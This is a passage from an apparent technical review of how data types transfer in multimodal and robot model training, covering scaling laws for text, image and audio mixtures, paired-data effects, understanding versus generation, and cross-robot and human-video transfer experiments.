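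The law can also produce odd recommendations. For a model with 120 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, it recommends 5.3 passes through the audio data, although Khandelwal and colleagues find that repetition beyond two passes is rarely worth the compute. This is probably because repeated tokens count towards audio's share of the mixture. A fifth pass teaches the model little but still raises audio's effective parameters in the formula.

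Khandelwal and colleagues present their work as a method for fitting such laws, not as a universal law. They have not tested the method far beyond 10 billion active parameters or a trillion tokens, or on long videos. The tokenisers, the loss, the quality of the data and the design of the experts could all change the coefficients, but the researchers expect the ranking of models and mixtures to hold.

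### What images cost in compute

To measure interference, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained mixture-of-experts models on up to 250 billion text tokens, either alone or with added image-text data. They then estimated how much more compute a joint model needs to match a text-only model's loss on text.

| Image-text tokens per text token | Extra compute if the developer keeps all the text and adds the image-text data | Extra compute needed to match the text-only model |
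|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 9.8% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 16.9% |

At equal compute, the joint model is worse at text and would need up to 16.9% more compute to match the text-only model. But a developer who keeps all the text and also trains on the additional data uses more than that extra amount, so the joint model should end up slightly better at text. These estimates assume that the developer can choose the best model size for each compute budget, so the result may not hold for a model of fixed size.

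The gain at equal text data could come from the images or from the text that accompanies them. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training pairs of models on the same text in the same order, with blank padding in place of the images for one model in each pair. The loss on plain text differed by an average of only 0.006%. If the same holds in the earlier experiment, which used the same amounts of data, any gain there came from the additional text.

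Training with images improved performance on some text-only tasks. On a set of spatial reasoning tests, the largest model scored 44.3% when trained with images and 39.9% when trained with padding. The advantage was clearest in locating objects, following routes and planning how to stack blocks. It appeared at five of the six model sizes but did not grow steadily with size, and was only about 1.2 points at two of the larger sizes. Wu and colleagues do not report repeated runs. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn something useful about space from images without a change in its average loss on text.

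### Why the studies disagree about text

Four groups trained text together with images or speech and reached different conclusions about the effect on text.

| Study | Largest model | Form of the images or speech | Effect on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | 30 billion parameters | Discrete tokens, which the model also predicts | Competition with speech at first, then a gain averaged over both |
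| Khandelwal and colleagues | 12.6 billion (3.8 billion active) | Discrete tokens, which the model also predicts | Harm from vision, nothing clear from audio |
| Wu and colleagues | 3 billion active | Continuous patches, which the model only reads | Small gain at equal text data, loss at equal compute |
| *Beyond Language Modeling* | 13.5 billion (1.5 billion active) | Features from a pretrained encoder, which the model also generates | Little difference at equal compute |

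*Beyond Language Modeling* provides the strongest evidence that joint training does not generally reduce performance. At its largest compute budget, a joint model without a mixture of experts reached a text perplexity of 13.3, compared with 13.6 for a text-only model (lower is better). With a mixture of experts, the text-only model did slightly better, at 12.0 compared with 12.3.

The same study attributes the harm that others found to image captions, whose language differs from that of web pages, rather than to the images themselves. The researchers kept the amount of text at 520 billion tokens and added an equal amount of other data. Adding video without any text slightly improved the loss on ordinary web text, while adding captioned images gave the worst result.

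All the vision data in Khandelwal and colleagues' experiments came with captions, so their coefficient of −0.558 from vision to text may partly measure the effect of one kind of text on another. They did not train on images alone, which would have separated the effect of the images from that of the captions. Having to generate images may also matter. Wu and colleagues' models never had to predict an image, which leaves more of the network free for text.

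The models also differ in how they use their experts. In *Beyond Language Modeling* and in Shukor and colleagues' image-text models, many experts came to specialise in one modality. In Khandelwal and colleagues' largest models, text, vision and audio used the same experts in almost the same proportions. The strong competition for capacity that Khandelwal and colleagues measured may therefore be partly due to their routers.

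### Do larger models escape interference?

The two main formulas give different answers because they have different mathematical forms. In Aghajanyan and colleagues' law, the possible gain is constant while the penalties shrink, so a large enough model moves from competition to synergy. In Khandelwal and colleagues' law, a modality with negative coefficients keeps the same fraction of the parameters at every model size. With audio at 10% of the mixture, a model ten times as large would still keep only 0.19 of its parameters for audio. The loss penalty would be about half as large, but it could never become a gain.

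Khandelwal and colleagues deliberately left out a constant gain from other modalities. They argue that a model with unlimited target data and capacity would already have learned everything it could about the target, so other modalities could not lower its loss further. That is reasonable for one modality measured on its own. They accept that a constant may be appropriate when the loss covers two paired modalities, since a picture makes its caption easier to predict.

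Larger models probably lose less to interference, as both formulas imply, but the measurements do not settle whether competition between modalities turns into synergy. The only direct observation of that change is in the 30-billion-parameter speech and text model, and it concerns an average over the two modalities. None of these studies shows a modality that suffers from another in small models and benefits from it in large ones. Wu and colleagues' compute penalty is the same at every scale only because they fitted the same exponent to every mixture. The largest models in use today are also far bigger than any tested in these studies.

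### What depends on the tokeniser

Many of these results depend on how the designers turn data into tokens. The formulas measure each data type's share in tokens rather than in hours or pictures. Khandelwal and colleagues' audio tokeniser produces 40 tokens per second, so 10 billion tokens hold about 69,000 hours of sound. At the 50 tokens per second that Aghajanyan and colleagues used, the same recordings would become 12.5 billion tokens. In a mixture with 90 billion other tokens, audio's share would rise from 10% to 12.2%, and every coefficient that multiplies a share would have to change to describe the same recordings.

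The tokeniser also affects what the model has to learn. Tokens that mostly represent speech sounds are more like written language than tokens that also preserve the speaker's voice and background noise. This might be why training on speech and text together eventually improved performance on both in one study, while training on audio had no clear effect on text performance in the other. Testing this would require training the same model on the same recordings, once with each tokeniser.

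Whether text helps or harms image modeling may depend on how the images are represented. Khandelwal and colleagues found that text harms vision when the model predicts discrete image tokens. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, the model generates continuous image features by a form of diffusion, and adding text to a fixed amount of vision data consistently lowered the image loss.

Fitted constants may not carry over between similar models, either. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) describes a scaling law for language models trained on images after text pretraining. The law fits the Falcon3 family well from 1 to 10 billion parameters. But Falcon3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B follow different loss curves despite their similar size and identical multimodal training recipe. The paper attributes this difference to how much text each model was pretrained on, which parameter count doesn't capture.

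### Robot and game actions

None of these studies fits a scaling law that covers robot or game actions. *Beyond Language Modeling* comes closest because its training data include videos of moving robots with the movement commands written as text, but its scaling laws cover only text and images.

Extending the directional law to a model like Gato would take a great many runs. The law has six transfer coefficients for three modalities, and 268 runs were not enough to estimate all six precisely. It would have 132 coefficients for the twelve simulated control domains in Gato's results. Because robot recordings are scarce, the law would also have to predict the value of training on the same recordings many times. Finally, it would need a definition of a domain's share that covers cases like Gato's stacking data, where most of the tokens are observations that the model does not predict.

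Even if these laws fit well, they might predict the wrong quantity. They predict loss rather than success at a task, and Cowling's robot trials showed that the two do not always improve together.

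## Experiments on paired data, and on models that both read and generate images

The joint-training laws account for how much of each modality a mixture contains, but not how often the modalities occur together. A photograph with its caption is a paired example, while a photograph or a page of text on its own is unpaired. Two datasets can have the same number of images and sentences even if one consists entirely of pairs and the other has none.

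Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, varied the pairing while keeping the amount of each modality fixed. With D₁ examples of one modality, D₂ of the other and n_p pairs, the paired share is

$$p = \frac{2 n_p}{D_1 + D_2}$$

For example, if 4,000 of 10,000 images belong with 4,000 of 10,000 recordings, p is 0.4.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

How much pairs matter depends on what a task requires from each modality. Ma and Narayanan split the information that two inputs X₁ and X₂ give about a label Y into four parts:

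$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

R is redundant information, which either input provides alone. U₁ and U₂ are each unique to one input. S is synergistic information, which is available only from both inputs together.

Their digits task contains equal amounts of all four. A network receives a picture of four handwritten digits and a recording of four spoken digits, and has to give four digits as its answer:

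1. The first appears only in the picture (U₁).
2. The second occurs only in the recording (U₂).
3. The third is the same in both (R).
4. The fourth is the sum of a picture digit and a spoken digit, modulo 10 (S). If the picture shows 7 and the voice says 5, the answer is 2. The 7 alone reveals nothing, because all ten answers are still equally likely.

Two other settings use photographs and text.

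| Setting | Task | Network | Synergistic share of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Give the four digits | 0.48 million parameters, trained from scratch | 25% |
| VQA | Answer a question about a photograph | 5.3-million-parameter classifier on frozen image and text features | About 6% |
| NLVR2 | Judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true | 210 million parameters, pretrained and then fine-tuned | All of it |

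The last two shares are estimates. In VQA, much of the answer can often be guessed from the question alone. In NLVR2, models that received only the photographs or only the sentence never beat chance, so Ma and Narayanan treat all the useful information as synergistic.

### What pairs add

Only paired data lowered the synergistic part of the loss. In the digits task with 8,000 examples per modality, 24,000 extra unpaired images or recordings reduced the total loss from 1.26 to 1.10 but did not improve results on the sum digit. Extra unpaired data did not help on NLVR2 either.

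More pairs lowered the total loss in all three settings, but part of this gain came from the test format. Every test example contained both modalities, so training on pairs also trained models on that format. To remove this advantage, Ma and Narayanan hid the recording when they tested the picture-only digit, and the picture when they tested the recording-only digit. Pairing then made no difference on either digit. Pairs therefore teach a model to combine two inputs, and to use what it learned from unpaired data when both inputs are present. In VQA, for example, 124,000 extra questions without images lowered the loss by 0.92 when the model had 128 pairs, and by 1.20 when it had 4,000.

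Loss normally starts to fall as soon as a model gets more data. The synergistic loss instead stayed at chance until the model had enough pairs. For the digits task, Ma and Narayanan estimate this threshold as

$$n^* = \max(2{,}900,\; 40{,}000 / k)$$

where k is the number of passes through the data. With ten passes, the model needs 4,000 pairs. With twenty, 2,000 pairs would provide enough repetitions, but the minimum of 2,900 different pairs applies.

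In some of their own runs, with 32,000 examples per modality and 40 passes, the formula gives 2,900 pairs, but accuracy on the sum digit rose above chance only at 16,000 pairs for a simple feedforward network, 24,000 for a transformer and 32,000 for the convolutional network of the main experiments. The evidence that a threshold exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its value. In NLVR2 the threshold varied between runs, with a median of 2,552 pairs.

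The order of the training examples also mattered. Mixing paired and unpaired examples throughout training lowered the synergistic loss by 0.60, while leaving all the pairs until the end lowered it by only 0.15. When the pairs came first, the model learned to add the digits but lost that ability later in training.

### A scaling law with a threshold

Ma and Narayanan give each kind of information its own term:

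$$L = E_N + L_R + L_{U_1} + L_{U_2} + L_S, \qquad L_S = \frac{B_S}{1 + (n_p/n^*)^{\gamma}}$$

E_N is the loss that a network of fixed size would still have with unlimited data. The redundant term shrinks with data from either modality, each unique term shrinks with data from its own modality, and the synergistic term shrinks only with paired data. If γ is large, L_S stays close to B_S until n_p approaches n*, and then falls.

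They fitted the law to runs in which less than half the data was paired, then used it to predict the results of fully paired runs. The average error was 3.2%, compared with 10.4% for the best earlier law, which they had extended with a term for pairing. But 3.2% was the best result among 16 versions of the new law, and the basic version, without the threshold or a discount for unpaired data, had an error of 9.9%. When predicting results for larger datasets, the best-scoring version did only slightly better than the extended earlier law, with an error of 4.5% compared with 5.1%.

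Ma and Narayanan tested small classifiers trained on labelled answers, not large generalists. They did not test models that learn to write captions, where the pairing itself provides the training signal. Their distinction still helps explain why Aghajanyan and colleagues could find a gain from speech without transcripts. Aghajanyan's model predicted each modality separately, so the task did not require it to combine a recording with a text.

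*Beyond Language Modeling* reports related evidence from larger models. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images plus 80 billion tokens of other data answered such questions better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of questions alone. This was true even when the other data were plain text or video without captions. Once a model has a reasonable number of pairs, unpaired data can apparently help more than additional pairs.

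### How text affects reading and generating images

A model can learn from a captioned image through image understanding, where it reads the image and outputs text, or image generation, where it reads text and outputs an image. Khandelwal and colleagues combined both tasks in their transfer coefficient of −0.583 from text to vision. When they refitted the law separately for each task, the coefficient was +0.400 for understanding and −0.716 for generation. In a mixture that is half text, each vision token would then be worth 1.22 tokens for understanding and 0.70 for generation.

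The positive number may overstate how much training on text improves image understanding. Khandelwal and colleagues measured understanding by the loss on caption words, and training on more English text lowers that loss even if the model recognises nothing more in the picture.

The negative number conflicts with later experiments by Han, Tong and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*. They kept the vision data fixed at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion text tokens. Image generation improved steadily as they added text, even when the model generated images without a prompt, so the improvement can't come only from better reading of prompts. The trend also held when the model predicted discrete image tokens, as Khandelwal and colleagues' models do, so the type of token probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The architecture might explain it, because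 Han and colleagues gave text and images separate feedforward blocks, while Khandelwal and colleagues used the same experts for both.

The studies also disagree about how much image data large models need. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, the best number of training tokens for a compute budget C grew as C^0.53 for text and C^0.63 for images in models without a mixture of experts. The ideal ratio of image data to text data would then be 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion, and 51 times as high at a trillion, though the factor of 51 is an extrapolation far beyond the models tested. With a mixture of experts, the exponents were closer, at 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images. Khandelwal and colleagues found an exponent of 0.50 for both, which would keep the ratio constant.

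Han and colleagues nevertheless got good results with little image-generation data. They trained two 13.5-billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens each. Image-understanding data made up 25% of the tokens for both models, while image-generation data made up 25% for one and 5% for the other, which got more text instead. The model with less generation data followed prompts slightly better, scoring 0.482 against 0.467 on the GenEval test, but its image loss was worse, at 0.272 against 0.261. A small share of generation data may therefore be enough for following prompts but not for modelling images as accurately as possible.

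### Whether generation and understanding help each other

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence in *MetaMorph* that training on other visual tasks helps a model generate images. They fine-tuned a language model to output both text and the features that a pretrained vision encoder would compute for an image. A separate diffusion model turned those features into pictures. When trained only on generation, the model still produced poor images after more than 3 million examples. When it was also trained on visual understanding and other visual data, about 200,000 generation examples were enough for it to produce better ones.

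Tong and colleagues then varied one kind of data at a time. With 200,000 generation examples, increasing the number of image questions from 1 million to 7 million improved both understanding and generation. With 1 million questions, increasing the generation examples from 200,000 to 4 million also improved both, but understanding gained less. The model was trained to generate the same kind of features it used to read images, which may have made transfer unusually easy.

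Han and colleagues found that adding understanding data to a fixed amount of generation data improved generation, but adding generation data made no consistent difference to understanding. In *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), which compares over 30 models, those that also generate images usually did worse on standard understanding tests than the vision-language models they build on. They often differ from those base models in later training as well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generation.

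Han and colleagues used computer-rendered scenes of simple objects to look for effects that ordinary tests might miss. They removed one concept, such as the colour yellow, from either the understanding data or the generation data. Colours and shapes did not transfer in either direction. For example, a model that had learned to generate yellow objects could not answer questions about them. The understanding data helped models generate spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects, while the generation data helped understanding only slightly, with counting.

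They then fine-tuned the models on data that included the missing colour or shape. Models that could already generate the colour or shape learned to answer questions about it much faster than models that had never encountered it. Their accuracy, averaged over fine-tuning, was 13 to 27 percentage points higher. Learning to answer questions about a colour did not produce a similar speed-up in learning to generate it. Each test used only about 100 questions or prompts per concept and a single random seed, but gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

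### Choosing the task and the order of training

If generation leaves knowledge that a model can use only after further training, the order of training should matter. Ge, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OmniTaskonomy* with BAGEL, a model that already reads and generates images. In one task, the model received an image with its pieces shuffled and had to output either the restored image or the correct order as text. In another, it had to sort views of a picture at different zoom levels. In each task, the input and the problem were the same for image and text answers.

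Training on picture answers first and text answers second improved the text answers, and the gain grew with the number of picture examples. Mixing the two from the start gave weaker or less stable gains. On the zoom task, 100,000 picture answers followed by 1,000 text answers worked about as well as 10,000 text answers alone. The picture answers therefore replaced about 9,000 text answers, or 0.09 each, which is useful only if picture answers are much cheaper to collect.

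Han and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their pretraining runs, training on text, image understanding and image generation together gave better results on visual tasks than training on them one after another, in any of the six possible orders. But they wanted one model to retain all three abilities, and training in stages caused forgetting. Ge and colleagues started from a model that already had those abilities, and chose their training recipe based on text answers alone.

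Ge and colleagues next trained BAGEL on each of 19 image-output tasks before a common stage of text-output training, and tested 25 kinds of understanding. Five of the 19 kinds with more than 100 test questions improved significantly after at least one image task. Training to restore shuffled pictures raised scores on questions about spatial order by 6.8 points, and training to predict depth raised scores on questions about 3D distances by 3.6. Reading text in images never improved significantly. The baseline skipped the image-output stage, so some gains may come from extra training on images rather than from generating them.

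Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, added the generation and editing of geometric diagrams to a model's training on geometry problems. In a control, they used the same diagrams but asked for text descriptions instead of pictures. Averaged over four mathematics tests, the descriptions raised the score by 1.5 points and the pictures by 3.0, so about half of the gain required no image generation. Generating pictures did better on three of the four tests, and descriptions on the other.

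Wu and colleagues also found that the direction of transfer depends on which weights the two abilities share. They compared joint training with separate training for each ability, starting from the same language model.

| Design | Visual perception and spatial tests, separate → joint | Following detailed image prompts, separate → joint |
|---|---|---|
| One network for everything | 60.7 → 61.8 | 79.1 → 78.1 |
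| One branch for text, another for all images | 59.5 → 57.5 | 82.1 → 83.1 |
| One branch for text and images to read, another for images to generate | 62.4 (joint only) | 82.3 (joint only) |

Joint training helped understanding and harmed generation in the first design, and did the reverse in the second. The third design largely avoided this trade-off, but the comparison includes no separately trained versions of that design, and its joint version had an extra image-reconstruction task. The scores in the table show that one model can do both tasks well, but not that training on either task improved the other.

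Wu and colleagues did train separate versions of this design in narrower tests, where joint training improved both abilities. One test used icons described by short programs of drawing commands. With joint training, the score for writing a program to match a picture rose from 80.6 to 81.7, and the score for drawing the picture a program describes rose from 80.2 to 86.5. On questions about 3D space, the average over nine tests rose from 57.2 to 59.0, and the model made smaller errors when generating a scene from a new viewpoint. Wu and colleagues attribute these gains to knowledge that both tasks need, such as how drawing commands produce shapes.

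## Robot experiments: learning from other robots, from people and from the web

Robot training data are scarce and expensive. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, reports that Google needed 13 robots and 17 months to record about 130,000 demonstrations for RT-1, an early transformer for robot control. That is about 20 demonstrations per robot per day. Gao and colleagues point out that real attempts take up equipment, often need a person to supervise them and reset the scene, and may damage an object if they fail. The web supplies cheap text and pictures but hardly any motor commands. If recordings of other robots, videos of people or web data can replace some of the demonstrations, robotics has more to gain from transfer than text or image modelling does.

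Transfer is harder to achieve in robotics because robots differ in their joints, grippers, cameras and controllers, so a movement that works on one may be impossible on another. But the results are easier to interpret than a change in loss, since researchers can count how often a robot completes a task, such as putting a carrot on a plate.

### Pooling data from many robots

In the founding experiment, *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of more than a million recorded episodes, covering 22 kinds of robot. The collection was still growing when they trained their models, so they used data from only nine robot arms. They tested the models in 3,600 trials on six robots.

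The researchers aligned the datasets only roughly. They kept one camera view from each and described every action with seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for its opening. They rescaled these numbers for each dataset and sorted each into 256 bins. But they did not align the coordinate frames, and some datasets recorded positions while others recorded velocities. The same seven numbers could therefore produce very different movements on two robots.

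O'Neill and colleagues trained two existing designs, RT-1 and RT-2, on the pooled data and called the resulting models RT-1-X and RT-2-X. RT-1-X has 35 million parameters, while RT-2-X has up to 55 billion and starts from a pretrained image-and-text model. The researchers compared both with an RT-1 trained only on the target dataset and with the "original method", the model that each dataset's creators had developed for it.

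RT-1-X beat the original method on four of five small datasets, which covered tasks such as routing cables and opening doors. Its mean success rate was 50% higher, in relative terms, than that of either the original method or RT-1. The gain over RT-1 is good evidence of positive transfer, because the two models have the same architecture and size and differ only in RT-1-X's extra training data from other robots.

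Results differed on larger datasets. Bridge is a large set of demonstrations by the WidowX, a small robot arm. The Google Robot is the machine Google used for RT-1.

| Test | Original method | RT-1 | RT-1-X | RT-2-X (55 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge tasks, tested at Stanford | 13% | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| Bridge tasks, tested at Berkeley | 13% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Six skills of the Google Robot | – | 92% | 73% | 91% |

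RT-1-X did worse than RT-1 in all three tests, including by 19 percentage points on the Google Robot. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the small network underfits, meaning that it lacks the capacity to learn well from so many robots' data. Pooling data across robots therefore helped when the target robot had little data and hurt when it had plenty. Joint training in the MultiModel had likewise mainly helped tasks with little data. Displacement may also explain part of the loss, since RT-1-X may have practised the Google Robot's skills less than RT-1 did.

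RT-2-X clearly outperformed RT-1 in one of three tests and roughly tied with it in the other two, although O'Neill and colleagues write that it outperforms RT-1. It also has almost 1,600 times as many parameters as RT-1 and starts from web data, so the table can't show that the other robots' data helped it. The developers could use such a large network because these robots needed only 3 to 10 commands per second. They ran it on a cloud service instead of a computer beside the robot, which avoided the tight response-time limit that had kept Gato small.

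### Removing one ingredient at a time

A second set of tests better separates the effects of data, size and pretraining. O'Neill and colleagues gave the Google Robot tasks with objects and skills that appear in the WidowX's Bridge data but not in the Google Robot's own data. They also tested the models with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings.

| Model | Training | Skills from the other robot | Unfamiliar objects and surroundings |
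|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, 55 billion | Google Robot and web data | 27.3% | 62% |
| RT-2-X, 55 billion | All robot data and web data | 75.8% | 61% |
| RT-2-X, 55 billion | The same without Bridge | 42.8% | 54% |
| RT-2-X, 5 billion | All robot data and web data | 44.4% | 52% |
| RT-2-X, 5 billion | Web pretraining, then robot data alone | 48.7% | 47% |
| RT-2-X, 5 billion | Robot data alone, from random weights | 0% | 1% |

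The first two rows compare models of the same size and design. Adding other robots' data raised success on the new skills by 48.5 points. Removing Bridge took away 33 of those points, so most of the gain came from the one dataset that contains the skills. This is the study's best evidence that one robot can learn a skill from recordings of another. The remaining 15.5 points came from robots that had not supplied the tested skills.

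The other robots' data made no difference to how well the model handled unfamiliar objects and surroundings. O'Neill and colleagues had expected this, because RT-2 already generalised well thanks to its web pretraining. Surprisingly, the model trained without Bridge scored 8 points lower than the model trained without any other robots' data. Either some of the remaining datasets hurt performance, or differences of this size are within the noise.

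O'Neill and colleagues compare the model that started from random weights with the 5-billion-parameter model in the fourth row, which started from web-pretrained weights and also kept training on web data alongside the robot data. The fifth row is a better comparison because only the starting weights differ. In that comparison, web pretraining raised success from 0% to 48.7% on the new skills and from 1% to 47% on unfamiliar objects and surroundings.

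Robots can learn without a web-trained language model. RT-1-X learned useful behaviour with 35 million parameters, although its image encoder had been pretrained on labelled photographs. But a network with 5 billion parameters is probably far too large to learn both vision and control from the available robot recordings. Web pretraining gives it vision and language, so it has to learn only control from the scarce robot recordings.

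Model size also mattered, as did a short history of recent images. Removing this history cut the 5-billion-parameter model's success on the new skills from 44.4% to 14.5%. The 55-billion-parameter model reached 75.8% without any history. O'Neill and colleagues infer that more capacity allows more transfer. Their table only partly supports this, because it has no 5-billion-parameter model trained on the Google Robot alone. The larger model might simply be better at everything, whichever robots it learned from.

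The results of training on pooled datasets also depend on how much weight the developers gave each dataset. He and Xu describe ReMix, a method that learns these weights for parts of the Open X-Embodiment collection. The learned weights outperformed equal weights by more than 40% and human-chosen weights by more than 20%. A failure to find transfer may therefore be due more to the weighting than to the robots included.

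### CrossFormer and the difference between matching and transfer

The arms in the RT-X experiments all used the same seven-number format. In *Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning*, Doshi, Walke and colleagues (2024) trained one policy for robots that cannot share a format. Their model, CrossFormer, learned from 900,000 episodes recorded on 20 embodiments, including single arms, pairs of arms, wheeled robots and a four-legged robot.

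CrossFormer has 130 million parameters. All the robots share its transformer, but the model has four separate output layers. One gives the movement of a single gripper, another points for a vehicle to drive to, another 14 joint positions for a pair of arms, and the last 12 joint positions for four legs. Robots with different output layers can therefore still learn from each other through the transformer.

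Doshi and colleagues compared CrossFormer with the same architecture trained only on the target robot's data. They made these single-robot networks smaller, at 5 to 95 million parameters, to avoid overfitting the smaller datasets. CrossFormer's average success rate was 73%, against 67% for the single-robot networks (68% in the detailed results).

The six-point lead is weak evidence because the average counts each robot equally, so three flights by a small drone count as much as 48 trials of the WidowX arm. Almost all of the lead comes from the drone and from ALOHA, a two-armed robot. Converting the published rates for the arms back into numbers of successes gives the following.

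| Robot | Trials of each policy | Successes with target-robot data only | Successes with CrossFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX, four tasks | 48 | 20 | 19 |
| Franka arm, two tasks | 39 | 21 | 21 |
| ALOHA, two tasks | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| All arms | 107 | 51 | 54 |

CrossFormer succeeded three more times in 107 trials. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 percentage points worse to 16 better. Doshi and colleagues say their results do not yet show significant positive transfer. They also claim that the model absorbs all this data with no negative transfer, but the interval includes a moderate loss.

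CrossFormer's results are therefore evidence of rough parity, but not of transfer. It matched the single-arm specialist on the Franka, but it could have done so even if it had learned nothing about arms from the other robots' data. The match does suggest that the network had enough capacity for all the robots.

CrossFormer's larger lead over the best earlier methods, which averaged 51%, isn't evidence of transfer either, because those methods use different architectures. CrossFormer's architecture already beat them by a wide margin when trained only on data from a single robot.

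### What web data contribute

Two Google models from 2023 provided evidence that web data can help robots. PaLM-E, with 562 billion parameters, benefited from training on web-scale data and robot data together. RT-2 followed commands about objects and symbols that never appeared in its robot data. He and Xu call this the canonical evidence of transfer from the web to control. A robot that has never handled a particular toy can still recognize it if it has learned from web data what the toy looks like, and can then use a grip it learned on other objects.

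He and Xu conclude that web data help most with recognising objects, understanding instructions and breaking a task into steps, and least with contact and fine control. This fits the results for RT-2-X, which needed web pretraining to do anything useful but learned the WidowX's skills from that robot's recordings.

The benefit also depends on the baseline. Some developers take an image network pretrained on other data, freeze it and train only a small policy on top. One such network, R3M, was pretrained on first-person video of people and raised success by more than 20% over training from scratch on 12 simulated tasks. But according to He and Xu, a later study found that a carefully tuned network trained from scratch, with artificially varied images, matched or beat such frozen networks on most benchmarks. Another study found first-person video no better for pretraining than standard image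 datasets. Poor tuning had exaggerated the benefit of language pretraining in the frozen-transformer experiments of 2021, and it may also have exaggerated the benefit of frozen image networks.

Pretraining on video can also teach a network to predict what happens next. GR-1, a robot model from 2024, first learned to predict video and then trained on robot data. He and Xu give its results on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot must complete a chain of tasks. With video pretraining, success on the first task rose from 88.9% to 94.9% in familiar surroundings and from 82.3% to 85.4% in unfamiliar ones. Small gains per task add up because one failure ends the chain, and the average number of tasks completed in a row in unfamiliar surroundings rose from 2.40 to 3.06.

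Later systems mix so many data sources that it is hard to tell how much each one contributes. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (2025) trained on robot recordings, web data and written descriptions of subtasks, and could clean for minutes at a time in homes that were not in its training data. Gemini Robotics 1.5, from the same year, added a technique called Motion Transfer for sharing skills between three kinds of robot. He and Xu list its technical report among those that show what a system can do but make it hard for outsiders to repeat the comparison with equal data. For π0.5, a later study of human video includes an ablation of the robot data.

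### Learning from people

Filming people is easier than operating robots, but ordinary video contains no robot commands and little information about force. LAPA, another system in He and Xu's survey, infers a substitute for the missing commands. It compresses the visible change between two video frames into a code and trains a model to predict these codes. The model then learns from a small set of robot recordings which real command goes with each code.

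In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) treated people as one more kind of robot. People wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist while doing household tasks. Software tracked their hands and converted the movement of the palm and two fingers into the format used for a robot's gripper. The software could not reliably estimate when a hand opened or closed, so the model learned to operate the gripper from robot data alone.

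The team recorded 14 hours of human activity for four tasks. For each task, the robot data covered a similar task, but only the human video showed the new element. For example, the robot data showed how to put eggs into cartons, while the human video showed how to sort them by colour. They fine-tuned π0.5 with and without the human video, using equal shares of human and robot data for the version with video.

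| Task | What only the human video showed | Without human video | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give success rates, the third measures correctly placed objects, and the fourth gives sorting accuracy. Kareer and colleagues describe the improvement as nearly double. Two of the scores at least doubled, but the plain average rose by a little over half, from about 42% to 66%. The egg task is the most convincing because the robot could not have learned the sorting rule from its own recordings, and without the video it placed eggs into the cartons at random.

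The researchers then repeated the experiment with different amounts of robot pretraining. They started from an image-and-text model with no robot data, from models trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the combinations of scenes and tasks recorded on the target types of robot, and from the full π0.5, which also learned from many other robots. Human video did not help with no robot pretraining or only 25%. On the dresser task, it brought no gain up to 50% and may have reduced performance. At 75% and 100% it helped substantially, and adding the other robots' data increased the gain further.

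Removing the recordings of other robots from π0.5's training data made the model less able to learn from people. This helps explain why earlier studies disagree about human video, because the same 14 hours of it can help one model but not another.

Kareer and colleagues suggest that varied pretraining leads the network to represent human and robot activity in similar ways. When they plotted the network's internal vectors, human and robot data formed separate groups without robot pretraining and overlapped more as pretraining became more varied. Overlap and performance rose together, which is consistent with their explanation, but a generally better model could also produce both. More varied pretraining also meant more data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

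The study also compared human video with data recorded on the target robot itself. On the egg and dresser tasks, similar amounts of each led to nearly equal results, which favours video because filming a person requires no robot. On the table-clearing task, robot data did better, at 65% against 25% for human video. However, the paper's main results give 63% for human video, so the size of the gap is unclear. The researchers also collected 400 demonstrations, or 7.45 hours, of table clearing on a different robot arm. Like the human video, these helped, but less than data from the target robot.

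### Making other bodies' data usable

Several experiments from 2026 suggest that successful transfer depends heavily on how researchers match up the different bodies. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a test on four tasks for which the target robot, an ARX, had no demonstrations and had to use related skills recorded on another robot, the CobotMagic. The full model used one action format in which each number has the same meaning for every robot, and it succeeded in 55.0% of attempts. Success fell to 7.5% when the developers simply lined up each robot's numbers and filled the gaps with zeros. A version with only part of the alignment reached 12.5%.

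The published counts for individual tasks, such as 5 out of 10 for stacking blocks, suggest 40 trials per version, so the three rates correspond to 22, 3 and 5 successes. The gap between the first and the other two is too large to be due to chance. This ablation removes the alignment but keeps the data, so it shows that a network can be trained on the right recordings and still fail to use them. It doesn't measure how much the other robots' recordings contributed. CrossFormer's separate output layers avoid the need for a common format, but they may also make it harder for one robot's movements to inform another's.

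*Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) combines both kinds of test. The researchers trained policies for two real arms, with and without simulated data from other robots. Adding only the simulated data improved progress through the tasks by just 7%. The data helped more when the model also used representations designed to be similar when robots behave similarly. The simulated robots looked and moved differently from the real ones, which probably made the data hard to use without these representations.

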